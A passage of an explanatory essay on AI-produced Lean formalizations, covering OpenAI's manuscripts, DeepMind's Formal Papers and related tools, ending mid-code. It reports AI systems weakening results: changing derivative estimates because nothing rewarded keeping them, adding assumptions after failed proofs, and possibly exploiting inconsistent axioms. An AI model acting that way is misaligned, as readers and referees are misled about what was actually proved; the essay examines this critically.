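Three questions about OpenAI's result are easy to confuse.

- *Is the theorem true?* Lean answers this, up to the small chance that the formal statement is unfaithful, the checking failed or the axioms are inconsistent.
- *Is the written proof correct?* Lean doesn't answer this. People have to read the paper, or formalize its actual argument.
- *Does the formal proof follow the written one?* Lean doesn't answer this either. One has to compare the two, and in at least two places they differ.

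Bastounis and colleagues write that the Lean code "merely tells us that the theorem is correct", and they say they make no claim about whether the written proof is right. They recommend that OpenAI's paper go through the same peer review as any other.

Press reports have blurred the distinction. Quanta Magazine wrote that Lean had checked the *result*, which is accurate. Scientific American reported the company as saying that Lean had certified the *proof*, which readers could easily take to mean the paper. OpenAI describes the repository as formalizing the "results presented in" its papers. This is correct if "results" means the main theorems, but not if it includes every numbered lemma, since Lemma 8.6 is a counterexample.

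A correct formal proof is evidence that the written proof is correct, though it doesn't guarantee it. Bastounis and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the formal proof does not say anything about the correctness of the written one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before the formalization a reader gave the paper a 60 percent chance of being correct, a 20 percent chance of being a wrong proof of a true theorem, and a 20 percent chance of being a wrong proof of a false one. Lean's acceptance rules out the last possibility, so the chance that the paper is correct rises to 60/80, or 75 percent. The speed of the formalization is further evidence. A model that worked through a 165-page argument in 17 hours probably didn't have to replace much of the argument's structure, though it could have repaired many small errors.

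### Is faithful translation harder than the halting problem?

*Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, distinguishes translating statements from translating proofs. Bastounis and colleagues instead distinguish finding any Lean proof of a given formal statement, with a written proof as a guide, from translating a whole text so that every definition, theorem and proof keeps its meaning. They prove that no algorithm can always do the second, even with a device that solves the halting problem (whether a given computer program ever stops).

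Their argument starts from an invented textbook. The textbook's author picks a polynomial p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) with integer coefficients and defines N as the least natural number n for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The author then sets r = 1/(N + 1) and notes that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the text makes sense only if N exists. N doesn't exist for p = x₁ + x₂ − n, since x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution for every n. Bastounis and colleagues require a trustworthy translator to translate the passage when N exists and to report that it can't be translated when N doesn't.

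Deciding which of these applies is impossible in general when the polynomial has nine or more unknowns besides n. The proof has three steps:

1. The work that settled Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether an algorithm can tell which polynomial equations have whole-number solutions, gives a way to encode programs as polynomials. For any program one can write down a p such that p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has a solution exactly when the program halts on input n. Nine unknowns are enough.
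2. For that polynomial, "no solution" means that the program runs forever on input n. So N exists exactly when the program runs forever on at least one input.
3. Deciding this is harder than the halting problem. With a device that solves the halting problem, one could test the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and would eventually find a bad input if there was one. If the program halts on every input, the search never ends. A standard theorem of computability theory shows that no cleverer use of the device avoids this.

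The authors then add further layers of "for every" and "there exists" to the definition of N. They measure difficulty by the Solvability Complexity Index, the number of nested limits that a computation needs to reach the right answer. The halting problem has index 1. You can run the program for longer and longer, answering "it doesn't halt" until it does, and the answers eventually settle on the correct one, though you may never know that they have. The textbook problem has index 2, and each extra layer raises the index by one. A translator that had to handle every version would face a problem of infinite index, which is what the authors mean when they call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

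Lean doesn't protect against this, because an AI system can define N with Lean's infimum function, which returns 0 by default if N doesn't exist. Lean then accepts the identity. A translator could instead use `Nat.find`, which returns the least number with a property only if the user supplies a proof that such a number exists.

The theorem is correct, but it has little bearing on ordinary mathematical writing. It concerns a translator that must give a final verdict on *every* polynomial. It doesn't apply to a translator that may answer "I can't tell whether N exists, please prove it", which is how a competent referee would respond to the textbook. The halting problem is unsolvable in the same sense, yet programmers prove every day that particular programs halt. The same limit applies to any person who follows an algorithm, not only to AI.

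The ambiguity the authors describe is really an unproved assumption too. The sentence about N has a clear meaning, but it is hard to find out whether N exists. An author can resolve an ordinary ambiguity, such as whether they count 0 as a natural number, by answering a question. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) describes a student who set out to check their own handwritten theorems about rounding, including rules for when one computer number format contains another. An author in that position can explain exactly what each symbol means. The invented textbook's author can't help if they don't know whether N exists either.

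The theorem also doesn't explain what happened with Navier–Stokes, because telling m + 4 from m + 5 doesn't require solving the halting problem. The model changed the estimates because nothing in its task rewarded keeping them.

Better evidence about ordinary texts comes from ATLAS, a project in which Meta used AI to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales lists it among the milestones of 2026, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who were much less impressed. Jack McCarthy examined one book for which Meta had reported that 56 percent of the target statements were formalized, and judged that none of them were accurate. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry text and found that the system had proved only what Mathlib already contained. Other AI systems did most of the project's checking for faithfulness. These are informal verdicts on two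 books out of 26, but they suggest that current systems often fail to preserve meaning even in texts that contain no undecidable problems.

### When the written argument matters

The differences between OpenAI's two proofs matter to anyone who wants to use a piece of the argument elsewhere, though not to someone who only wants to know whether alternative C is true. Suppose a later paper applies Lemma 8.6 to a function that has m + 4 bounded derivatives but not m + 5. The estimate in OpenAI's paper could be adapted to cover that function, but the Lean version gives no bound for it, so it would be wrong to cite the lemma there as "verified in Lean".

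This especially affects quantitative work. In numerical analysis, an estimate that uses one more derivative may guarantee only a slower rate of convergence, or guarantee nothing for functions that aren't smooth enough. Two bounds can work equally well in a proof that a quantity is zero but give very different numbers when someone plugs in values.

Students are meant to learn a proof's argument as well as its result, so a student who learns the false factorization of x³ − x² − x + 1 has learned something wrong, even though the inequality is true. Bastounis and colleagues raise a similar worry about AI systems trained on mathematical papers, since incorrect written proofs with Lean certificates attached could enter the training data.

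Mathematicians also study a proof to find out what else its method can do. Howlett reports that within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, three mathematicians had posted a proof that the method can't be extended to fluids without an external force. They would not have learned this from knowing only that alternative C is true.

Translating the Lean proof back into ordinary mathematical writing would give people a second written argument, but it wouldn't show that the original paper's argument is correct. As Bastounis and colleagues point out, someone would still have to check that the new text matches the Lean code and that its reasoning matches the original paper's.

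A more practical step is to put each numbered lemma of a paper into Lean exactly as the paper states it, and publish a list pairing the two versions. Readers could then compare the lemmas one at a time, and would see a change from m + 4 to m + 5 in a single line. Referees, and newer tools that examine a written proof step by step, would still have to check the written reasoning between the lemmas. For Lemma 8.6 the extra work would be small, because the paper's proof of the estimate is only three sentences long.

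## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts: what share of new results came with a formal proof

On October 6, 2026, four weeks after its Navier–Stokes announcement, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems. Only some came with Lean code. Because OpenAI released them all on one day, readers can calculate what share of a large batch of new mathematics had a formal proof.

### How OpenAI produced the papers

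OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It published results for 372 of them, or about 9 percent. Most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

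OpenAI claims full solutions to 63 percent of the 372 problems and solutions to special cases of another 27 percent. Leech and colleagues count only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. A reader can sometimes test a counterexample directly, but has to read a general proof from beginning to end.

OpenAI released Lean versions of many of the proofs along with the papers. For ten results, it also published the prompt and a summary of the model's reasoning. The papers name only "OpenAI" as their author. Friedman objects to this in Proofs and Prompts, but is more troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians could check the solutions.

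### From 45 percent to 35 percent

Buzzard writes on the Xena Project blog that around 45 percent of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with some Lean code. In the same post he refers to 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, which would cover 40 percent of the papers if each theorem belonged to a different paper.

The two figures differ by about 35 papers, probably because they count different things. OpenAI grouped its papers into families, one for each problem, and one Lean theorem may apply to several papers in a family. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalog of 103 of the families on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, puts a "Lean" badge on each family that has a formalization, but the badge doesn't show which papers Lean has checked. For example, one family with a badge contains a paper proving the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about how hard it is to find approximate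 solutions to certain puzzles, and at least three other papers that prove related results directly.

Other counts fall in the same range. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues reported that 42 percent came with a complete Lean certificate, though that may be a share of the problems rather than of the papers. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives the share as "about a third" of the results.

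| Source | What it counts | Share | Number if out of 722 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xena Project | Papers with some Lean code | About 45% | About 325 |
| Leech and colleagues | Results with a complete Lean certificate | 42% | About 303 |
| Xena Project | Theorems with Lean code | 40% | 290 |
| Xena Project | The same, minus those whose code omits the main theorem | 35% | About 252 |
| Quanta Magazine | Results with formal proofs | About a third | About 240 |

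The fourth row is the closest measure of coverage. Buzzard found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems, the Lean code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, let alone prove it. Subtracting those leaves about 252, or 35 percent of 722. Subtracting them from the 325 papers instead leaves about 287, or 40 percent.

Buzzard's example is paper 194, on a conjecture that Christer Lech made in 1960 about multiplicity, a number that measures how singular a shape is at a point. Lech conjectured that this number never goes down when the ring describing the point is extended to a larger ring in a well-behaved ("flat") way. OpenAI's paper claims to prove this in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. Buzzard calls this already impressive, but readers still have to rely on the written proof for the full conjecture.

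OpenAI said only that the Lean code went with the papers, which is easy to misread as a claim that the code covered every main theorem. The 45 percent includes the Lech paper, which is not fully formalized. The mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on Mastodon, believes that the same is true of the paper on the homotopy hypothesis. That hypothesis, due to Alexander Grothendieck, identifies spaces, considered up to continuous deformation, with algebraic structures called infinity-groupoids.

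Even 35 percent is probably too high, because some of the formal statements may not be faithful. If 10 percent of them are wrong, the rate estimated for Formal Conjectures, about 25 of the 252 would not count and the share would fall to 31 percent. The real error rate could be higher or lower, since OpenAI's statements were produced differently and nobody has audited them all.

### Why some papers have no Lean code

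OpenAI's announcement gives no breakdown by field and doesn't explain why particular papers lack a formalization. OpenAI promises to add more formalizations as it obtains them. Buzzard has the impression that OpenAI published while some were still incomplete. That would fit the Lech paper, whose corollary presumably uses many of the same concepts as its main theorem, which makes an unfinished formal proof a more likely explanation than missing definitions.

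In other papers the definitions are probably the obstacle, and how much work they need varies greatly between fields. One of the combinatorics papers in Fortnow's catalog shows that five colors are not enough to color the plane if points exactly one unit apart must have different colors. Using only notions already in Mathlib, one can write this as:

```lean
def FiveColorsFail : Prop :=
  ¬ ∃ c : EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2) → Fin 5,
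      ∀ x y, dist x y = 1 → c x ≠ c y
```

Here `c` assigns one of five colors to each point of the plane, and the statement is that no such assignment works. But a theorem about the Hodge conjecture may need thousands of lines of definitions. The repository therefore probably has more Lean code for combinatorics than for algebraic geometry, but this is a guess based on how hard the statements are to write in Lean, and counting the files by field could prove it wrong.

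### Three papers withdrawn

OpenAI withdrew three of the papers on October 7. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code.

It is tempting to conclude that Lean code protects a paper from such errors. But suppose that errors had struck three of the 722 papers at random. The chance that all three would fall outside the 290 with Lean code is

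$$\frac{432}{722}\times\frac{431}{721}\times\frac{430}{720} \approx 0.21,$$

or about one in five. An outcome that happens by luck one time in five is weak evidence. And these were not three separate accidents. One mistake brought down all three papers, so the fairer comparison is with a single error landing in a paper without code, which would happen by luck 60 percent of the time.

A paper's subject may also explain why it has no Lean code. One of the withdrawn papers was about a special case of the Hodge conjecture, involving Weil classes on certain eight-dimensional shapes. Its theorem would have been hard to state in Lean whether or not the proof was right.

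If the sign error made the theorem false, a sound kernel would not have accepted a proof of a faithful formal version of it. This is a better argument for Lean's protection than counting withdrawals, but it covers only the theorem. The written proofs in papers with Lean code may still contain sign errors.

Repairs would make a more informative sample. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted 14 other proofs that needed repair, which they describe as normal for research at this level. If repairs were unrelated to each other and to Lean, about eight of the 14 would be expected in papers without code, and the chance of all 14 being in such papers would be less than one in 1,000. Many repairs to papers with code would show how often a correct Lean proof accompanies a flawed written one.

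Three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 percent, were withdrawn. The share with errors could be higher, because nobody can referee hundreds of research papers in a day.

### What outsiders have checked

According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by October 10 that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Buzzard wrote that people had still not gone through his four questions about Lean code for many of the papers. He added that he had no reason to expect the code to fail, and that anyone could look at it.

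The best-checked result is about the Riemann zeta function. A 199-page paper proves that neither this function nor any of the related Dirichlet L-functions has a zero with real part above 7/8. The nontrivial zeros lie symmetrically about the middle of the strip where the real part is between 0 and 1, so the theorem also rules out nontrivial zeros with real part below 1/8. These two regions make up a quarter of the strip. Previously, mathematicians could exclude only a sliver whose width shrinks toward zero. One consequence is that the number of primes below x differs from its predicted value by at most roughly x^(7/8).

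OpenAI did not get this result from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more than three hours of computing. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a misstatement. Someone outside OpenAI reran the Lean check and published the files. Leech and colleagues quote the number theorist Frank Calegari as saying that nobody had imagined a proof of this result that did not also yield the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, released six weeks later, implies OpenAI's theorem by a separate route.

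Other statements need more careful reading. The Unique Games paper proves that a program can translate any puzzle in 3SAT, a standard hard problem about satisfying a logical formula, into a "unique game" in polynomial time. A unique game is a list of constraints, each linking two variables so that the value of one determines the value of the other. Nearly all the constraints can hold at once if the puzzle has a solution, but only a tiny fraction can if it has none.

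If a formal version left out "in polynomial time", the program could solve the puzzle by trying every possibility, then output one fixed easy game if it found a solution and one fixed hopeless game if it didn't. The theorem would be almost trivial, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. OpenAI's file may well handle this correctly, but a person has to find and read its definition of polynomial time to check.

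### Papers without a formal proof

OpenAI warns in its notes on the release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Mathematicians have to judge the proofs of unformalized results by reading those in their own field, posting opinions and reporting errors. OpenAI publishes corrections in the repository.

Papers that depend on one another are especially hard to judge this way. One version of Hilbert's tenth problem asks whether an algorithm can tell if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. OpenAI's 62-page answer relies on two other new results from the same release, one about elliptic curves and one about modularity. Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed. If, for illustration, each of the three papers had a 90 percent chance of being right and their errors were independent, the whole argument would have a 73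 percent chance (0.9³) of being right. The withdrawals showed how one error can spread through dependent papers. A Lean proof of the answer would either include proofs of the two results or list them as assumptions.

The amount of reading is also a problem. About 470 of the papers have no formal version of their main theorem, so two referees for each would mean about 940 reports. A careful report on a long mathematics paper can take months, while the model needed about three hours for a typical result. OpenAI plans to fund workshops, conferences and special programs on major AI results, but this will help more with the most famous problems than with lesser-known ones, such as the mixing time of a card shuffle.

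More Lean proofs would reduce this backlog, and producing them is getting faster. Quanta Magazine reports that by November 9 Anthropic could formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours instead of 11 days. If OpenAI formalized the main theorems of the remaining 470 papers, mathematicians could learn whether the theorems are true by reading their statements and definitions instead of their proofs. That reading takes a minute for a theorem about coloring the plane, but could take a specialist weeks for one about Weil classes.

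## Google DeepMind's Formal Papers: how much of the published literature has been formalized

In early December 2026 Google DeepMind released Lean translations of papers that people had already written, whereas OpenAI's manuscripts were new mathematics by an AI system. The company created its first repositories on December 2, and an outside count three days later found 27,939 papers in 42 repositories, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind formalizes thousands of scientific papers with AI* (2026). The company did not announce the project, and users of the social network X came across it that Saturday, Noles reports in *DeepMind turned 28,000 papers into code*. Nearly all the entries list the company's Gemini 4 model as the translator.

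Each repository covers a period of publication, the earliest being before 1500. Nineteen of the 42 still contain only a license and a short description. About 94 percent of the papers date from 2020 or later, and most come from arXiv, the main archive of preprints in mathematics and computer science. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counts 5,483 papers from 2026 alone and nearly 240,000 Lean files in all in *倒反天罡！谷歌AI狂查28000篇人类论文，重验2300年人类数学史* (2026).

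None of the files contains a `sorry`. But 1,109 of the entries, or 4.0 percent, have a section headed "Refuted Key Results", where Gemini recorded that an important claim was false as translated. Noles puts the rate at 2.1 percent for mathematics papers and 5.9 percent for computer science papers.

The front page of Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers* gives neither a rule for choosing papers nor the number attempted, so Gemini's success rate is unknown. It succeeded with more than nine in ten papers if it tried 30,000, but if it tried 300,000, the collection holds roughly the easiest tenth. The catalog shows statements from each paper beside their Lean versions. The heading "Refuted Key Results" suggests that Gemini concentrated on each paper's main claims, though at least one entry covers the proof of a single lemma.

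According to the same page, the faithfulness of the statements remains experimental and needs human verification. So far, the papers are tagged as reviewed by an AI agent, with their authors not yet contacted.

### Theorems that rest on "megatheorems"

Many papers use a deep theorem from someone else's paper. When the project had no formal proof of such a theorem, it added the theorem to Lean as an axiom and called it a megatheorem. Radar Digital reports that each paper's metadata lists the megatheorems it uses. For papers that use them, Lean has checked only that the result follows if the megatheorems are true as stated.

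The last three words carry a risk that an ordinary citation doesn't. Bertrand's postulate says that for every n of at least 1, some prime is greater than n and at most 2n. Suppose a translator adds it as an axiom and forgets the condition on n:

```lean
axiom bertrand (n : ℕ) : ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ n < p ∧ p ≤ 2 * n
theorem disaster : False := by
  obtain ⟨p, _, h₁, h₂⟩ := bertrand 0
  omega
```

For n = 0 the axiom implies that some prime is greater than 0 and at most 0. The tactic `omega`, which handles inequalities between whole numbers, can derive a contradiction from this, and Lean will then accept a proof of any statement. This example is invented, since Mathlib has a real proof of the postulate. An attempt to prove the faulty version would have failed at n = 0, but no such attempt is made for a megatheorem.

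With megatheorems, the chance of inconsistent axioms (A in the error bound) is no longer tiny. It depends on how accurately an AI system stated the megatheorems, and misstatements are common even among experts. Most misstated axioms won't affect the papers that use them, because the proofs use them as intended. But an agent stuck on a hard proof may happen to find a contradiction in the axioms and use it. The metadata makes it possible to do a strict count of coverage, which would leave out every paper whose axiom report lists a megatheorem.

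### Two percent, or less

The refutation rates imply that about half of the collection, or about 14,000 papers, is mathematics. If a fraction m of the papers are in mathematics and the rest are in the other field, then 2.1m + 5.9(1 − m) = 4.0, which gives m = 0.5.

Mathematicians have posted about 700,000 papers to arXiv and now add about 50,000 a year. The index zbMATH Open lists about five million mathematical publications, most from the last hundred years. These figures could be off by 10 or 20 percent, which makes little difference here.

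| Set | Formalized | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics papers on arXiv from 2026 | About 2,700 | About 50,000 | 5% |
| All mathematics papers on arXiv | About 14,000 | About 700,000 | 2% |
| All indexed mathematical publications | About 14,000 | About 5 million | 0.3% |
| *Annals* papers, 2020 to mid-2026: main theorem stated | 50 | 207 | 24% |
| *Annals* papers, 2020 to mid-2026: main theorem stated and proved | 40 | 207 | 19% |

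The first row assumes that half of the 2026 papers are mathematics, the same share as in the whole collection. The last two rows come from the handwritten statements by Browning and colleagues and the proofs that outside teams had submitted by October. These are the most reliable figures in the table because people vetted every statement and an independent system checked every proof.

The first three rows count papers, and a paper usually makes many claims. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to formalize 20 papers on mathematical optimization in full, including definitions, algorithms and lemmas. Each paper had about 25 items, with roughly one Lean file per item. Formal Papers has between eight and nine files per paper. This would be consistent with the collection covering a third of each paper's contents, though it is weak evidence because files can be any length.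 If so, Formal Papers covers about 0.7 percent of the claims in arXiv's mathematics papers.

Counting papers can also hide mistakes in translation. All 20 of the optimization projects compiled without a `sorry`. Four experts then compared the statements with the papers, two experts to a paper, and judged 473 faithful. Bai and colleagues report this as 95.7 percent of 494 items, but their counts for the individual papers add up to 497, which makes it 95.2 percent. Seven of the 20 papers had at least one wrong item, so only 13, or 65 percent, were completely faithful. If the mistakes had been distributed at random among the items, only about seven papers would have had none.

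Some of these mistakes arose because the system could add an assumption to a statement after repeatedly failing to prove it. Sometimes it assumed a key fact that the paper derives. If the 65 percent figure also held for Formal Papers, the 2 percent would fall to 1.3 percent. The true figure could well be lower, since the optimization agents worked from a library of background theory their designers had prepared, and few fields have such a library.

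These counts don't include what other projects have formalized. Much of the older literature is in Mathlib in some form, but without links to the original papers.

### Mathlib, textbooks and famous theorems

Mathlib has about 285,000 theorems, far more than any university curriculum, but most are small facts that a textbook would use without comment, such as how a sum behaves when one of its terms is zero. The number of theorems is therefore a poor measure of how much mathematics the library covers. A better measure is whether mathematicians can state recent theorems with it, which varies enormously by field.

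| Field | *Annals* papers | Main theorem stated in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatorics | 13 | 8 (62%) |
| Convex and discrete geometry | 10 | 6 (60%) |
| Number theory | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Group theory | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Algebraic geometry | 54 | 8 (15%) |
| Differential geometry | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Partial differential equations | 29 | 2 (7%) |
| Topological groups and Lie groups | 16 | 0 |

A paper can belong to several fields. Browning and colleagues started with the easiest statements while trying to cover many fields, so a low figure for a field means that its statements were hard to write, not that anyone had shown they were impossible to write. They say that theorems in symplectic geometry, Lie theory, the theory of moduli stacks and other areas are often "essentially impossible to even state right now".

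Once a theorem had been stated formally, a proof usually followed. Outside teams proved 28 of the 36 theorems rated easiest to state and all 11 in the next class, though some of those 11 have very difficult proofs. For recent pure mathematics, then, missing definitions now limit coverage more than missing proofs do.

Measured coverage is higher for textbooks and lists of famous theorems. Meta's ATLAS project covers 26 textbooks, though Lean users who looked at two of them found little that was both accurate and new. Freek Wiedijk keeps a list of 100 theorems and the proof assistants that have proofs of them. Fermat's Last Theorem was the only one left without a formal proof in any system, so Anthropic's proof completes the list. Both 100 percent of Wiedijk's list and 0.3 percent of the indexed literature are reasonable measures of coverage. People chose the 100 theorems because they were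 famous, and volunteers spent more than 20 years formalizing them for the same reason.

### In principle and in practice

Hardly anyone now argues that some kinds of mathematics are beyond a proof assistant. *The Shape of Math To Come* (Kontorovich, 2025) cites Buzzard's lecture at the 2022 International Congress of Mathematicians for the argument that Lean's framework can accommodate essentially any mathematics. Much of the support is practical. By the time of the lecture, Lean users had defined perfectoid spaces, which are among the more elaborate objects in modern number theory, without running into any limit of the logic.

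Kontorovich also wrote, in September 2025, that he could not even state most of the theorems he cared about. He describes the difficulty as a race. If mathematics grows at a rate δ and formal libraries at a rate ε, the formalized share after t years is

$$\frac{F(t)}{M(t)} = \frac{F(0)}{M(0)}\,e^{(\varepsilon-\delta)t}.$$

Kontorovich believed that δ is larger than ε, in which case the formalized share of the literature shrinks toward zero however long people work. He thought only automation could reverse this, and Formal Papers suggests that it might. Its 14,000 mathematics papers equal more than three months of new ones on arXiv, so four such releases a year would keep pace if the remaining papers were no harder than the ones Gemini has done, but they probably are harder.

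Missing background is the largest obstacle. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (2026) sorts what statisticians can't find in Mathlib into three groups: results that are absent, results that are there in a form that doesn't fit the theorem one wants to state, and results whose ingredients are all there but haven't been combined. Mathlib had no definition of convergence in distribution for random variables, which is taught in any first course in mathematical statistics, until October 2025.

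Human review limits how fast the gaps close. According to *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026), at least two maintainers must review each addition to Mathlib, and they usually keep to their own areas. Additions in a field that no maintainer works in can therefore wait a long time. Other collections accept more material, but their definitions are less certain to be correct. Lean Pool, an archive of 129 projects and 900,009 lines, relies on automatic tests and language models instead of human reviewers, and Formal Papers has its own shared library, PaperLib.

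The written papers also cause trouble because they leave out conventions that every expert in the field knows. Browning and colleagues were surprised by how often this happens. An analyst may write "the Fourier transform" for an operation on functions or for one on distributions (generalized functions), and may write "solution" for any of several notions, some of which allow the solution to have corners. An expert can usually tell which one the author means, often from a step late in the proof, but in Lean the definition has to specify it.

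Pictures and the word "clearly" raise a similar problem because they can hide steps in a proof. A closed loop drawn without crossing itself clearly has an inside and an outside, but a full proof of this fact, the Jordan curve theorem, takes pages. A geometer who draws such a loop in an argument is using the theorem, perhaps without noticing, and a formal version has to cite it. In other papers, the missing step is a computation. The author ran a program and reports its output, so the formalizer must either have the kernel repeat the calculation or trust compiled code.

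Some mathematicians doubt the value of a large number of formalizations. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, want formal versions of almost all definitions, theorems and proofs, but they call a lousy formalization worse than none. A formal proof of a theorem nobody doubted is useful only if people can build on it. After the company Math Inc formalized Viazovska's sphere-packing theorems, the project's original team tried to clean up the AI-written code but found it easier to start again.

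Their essay came out seven weeks before Formal Papers, and its argument applies only partly to that project. Mathematicians already believed Viazovska's theorems and Fermat's Last Theorem, but most of the 27,939 papers have had a few careful readers at best, so checking whether they are right has some value even if nobody reuses the code.

### Errors in published papers

Noam Zeilberger, a computer scientist, found a 2018 paper of his in the collection. The formalization exposed a faulty step in the proof of one lemma and included an easy fix. Zeilberger immediately agreed that the step was wrong and found it embarrassing in hindsight. The lemma itself was true, which is probably why the referees read the passage too quickly to notice. Zeilberger finds some of the Lean code sloppy but considers the project clearly useful, and believes he would have caught the mistake himself if he had formalized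 the results while writing the paper.

His lemma is not a "refuted key result", since nothing refuted it. In each of the 1,109 flagged papers, Gemini failed to prove a claim, then found a counterexample that Lean accepted. 新智元 describes a flagged paper on Bayesian learning in which several theorems assume that a loss function, a measure of error, reaches its minimum. Gemini's counterexample is a curve that keeps falling toward 0 without reaching it. The entry adds the missing condition and proves the corrected theorems.

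Google DeepMind warns that a flag does not necessarily mean the paper is wrong. A counterexample refutes the claim as Gemini wrote it, which may differ from the paper's claim because Gemini mistranslated it or missed a convention. The 4 percent figure could therefore overstate the true error rate. It could also understate it, because it leaves out faulty proofs of true statements, such as Zeilberger's, and any claims that Gemini corrected during translation without noting the change.

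There is good reason to suspect that it is too low. Seven of the 50 *Annals* theorems (14 percent) were false as printed, though nearly always for trivial reasons. In his exchange with Paulson on a mailing list for Isabelle users, Manuel Eberl wrote that formalizing any nontrivial written proof will probably turn up mistakes, gaps or missing cases, and he thought this was at most a slight exaggeration.

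Projects also differ in what they count as an error. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers with language models and Lean, separates three types of problem. In three published papers, it found three false statements, with counterexamples that Lean accepted, four statements that needed an unstated assumption, and six gaps in the written arguments. The error count for these papers is therefore three if it includes only false statements, or 13 if it includes every problem. The higher refutation rate in computer science could likewise mean that its papers contain more errors, or only that they leave more unstated.

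### Asking the author

*PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a tool that consults a paper's author during formalization, because a statement that Lean shows to be false can usually be repaired in several ways, and a model has no way to determine which one the author would choose. The tool splits the paper into definitions, lemmas and theorems, and a language model reviews each one for ambiguity and errors before any Lean code is written. If the text allows two readings and the context doesn't settle which is meant, the run stops until the author answers. The author also decides on any repair that would substantially change a main result, and sees every proposal in ordinary mathematical notation.

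The tool's designers tried it on three of their own papers. In one, all 12 results held as printed. In another, five of seven results needed revision, and in the third, 15 of 29 did. Two results in the third paper were false and could not be repaired without changing the claim, though neither was a main result. Altogether, 20 of 48 results needed some change. The papers may not be typical, because they were written by people who wanted to test the tool.

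The paper with seven results is about the effect of a treatment when some hidden noise is extreme, for example the effect of a flood barrier in the worst storms. One proposition gives a formula for this effect on two conditions: whether someone receives the treatment is independent of how they would respond to it, and the noise is independent of the treatment. The reviewing model found a counterexample, which in simplified form goes like this:

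1. Let the noise W be a random number of at least 1 that exceeds w with probability w⁻³. A coin flip decides who gets the treatment. Without it, everyone's outcome is 0.
2. With treatment, the outcome is W for people whose coin came up heads. For the others it would have been T(W) = (1 − W⁻³)^(−1/3). This function turns large values of W into values near 1 and the other way round, in such a way that T(W) has exactly the same distribution as W. So the coin tells you nothing about the response, and both conditions hold.
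3. Now look only at cases where W exceeds a large number t. The average of W/t in these cases is 3/2. The formula uses the people who were in fact treated, and so gives 3/2.
4. But the other half would have had outcomes near 1, which is negligible next to t. The true effect is half as large, 3/4.

The repaired proposition keeps the formula but requires, among other things, that the treatment be independent of the average response given the noise. A language model found the error by reading ordinary text, before the Lean stage began. Lean then confirmed that the revised results follow from the revised assumptions.

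That run also made explicit 94 interpretations that the paper, which has seven results, had left unstated. Google DeepMind's project had to choose such interpretations for 27,939 papers without asking anyone. Even with the author's answers, *PaperFormalizer* usually leaves results cited from other papers as explicit, unproved assumptions in the Lean code, much as Formal Papers does with megatheorems.

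Some mathematicians now formalize their own work as they go. Mitchell Taylor, who works on the analysis of equations and signals, took a ten-hour Lean course in late 2025 and says he was probably its worst student. In *Lean for the working mathematician* (2026), he explains that the course still taught him enough to check that AI-written code stated his theorems correctly. He lets a model write everything when he wants to find out quickly whether a theorem is right. When he wants to explore how a proof fits together, he guides the definitions and statements and leaves the rest to the model.

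Formalizing can also change the proof. *Banach lattices and phase retrieval* (de Dios Pont, Liehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the first paper that Taylor's group put into Lean. The original proof depended on a method for extracting limits from sequences of functions and was extremely hard to formalize. The group worked with language models to find a more elementary proof, and published both because they contained complementary ideas.

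Taylor also uses Lean to set what he calls checkpoints. A paper of over 100 pages on differential equations typically has five or six parts that hardly depend on each other until the end, when they must all fit together. He has Lean check each part as he finishes it, and can then take more risks with the next one.

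## A verified compression program and a physics result: claims about things outside mathematics

Lean can check claims about programs and physics only after someone has replaced the real thing with a mathematical model of it. Numbers, groups and functions don't need this step, because they have exactly the properties that follow from their definitions. What a program does on a laptop depends on the compiler, operating system and processor as well as its code. Physical theories are connected even more loosely to the things they describe.

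### What lean-zip proves

Countless programs contain zlib, a compression library written in C. In February 2026 Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, had Claude rewrite it in Lean with very little guidance. De Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes the steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, ran it through zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The project, lean-zip, took about 660 Claude sessions between February 19 and April 22, according to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026). The main theorem was ready within nine days. Without its name and a few prefixes, it amounts to this:

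```lean
∀ (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8), data.size < 1024^3 →
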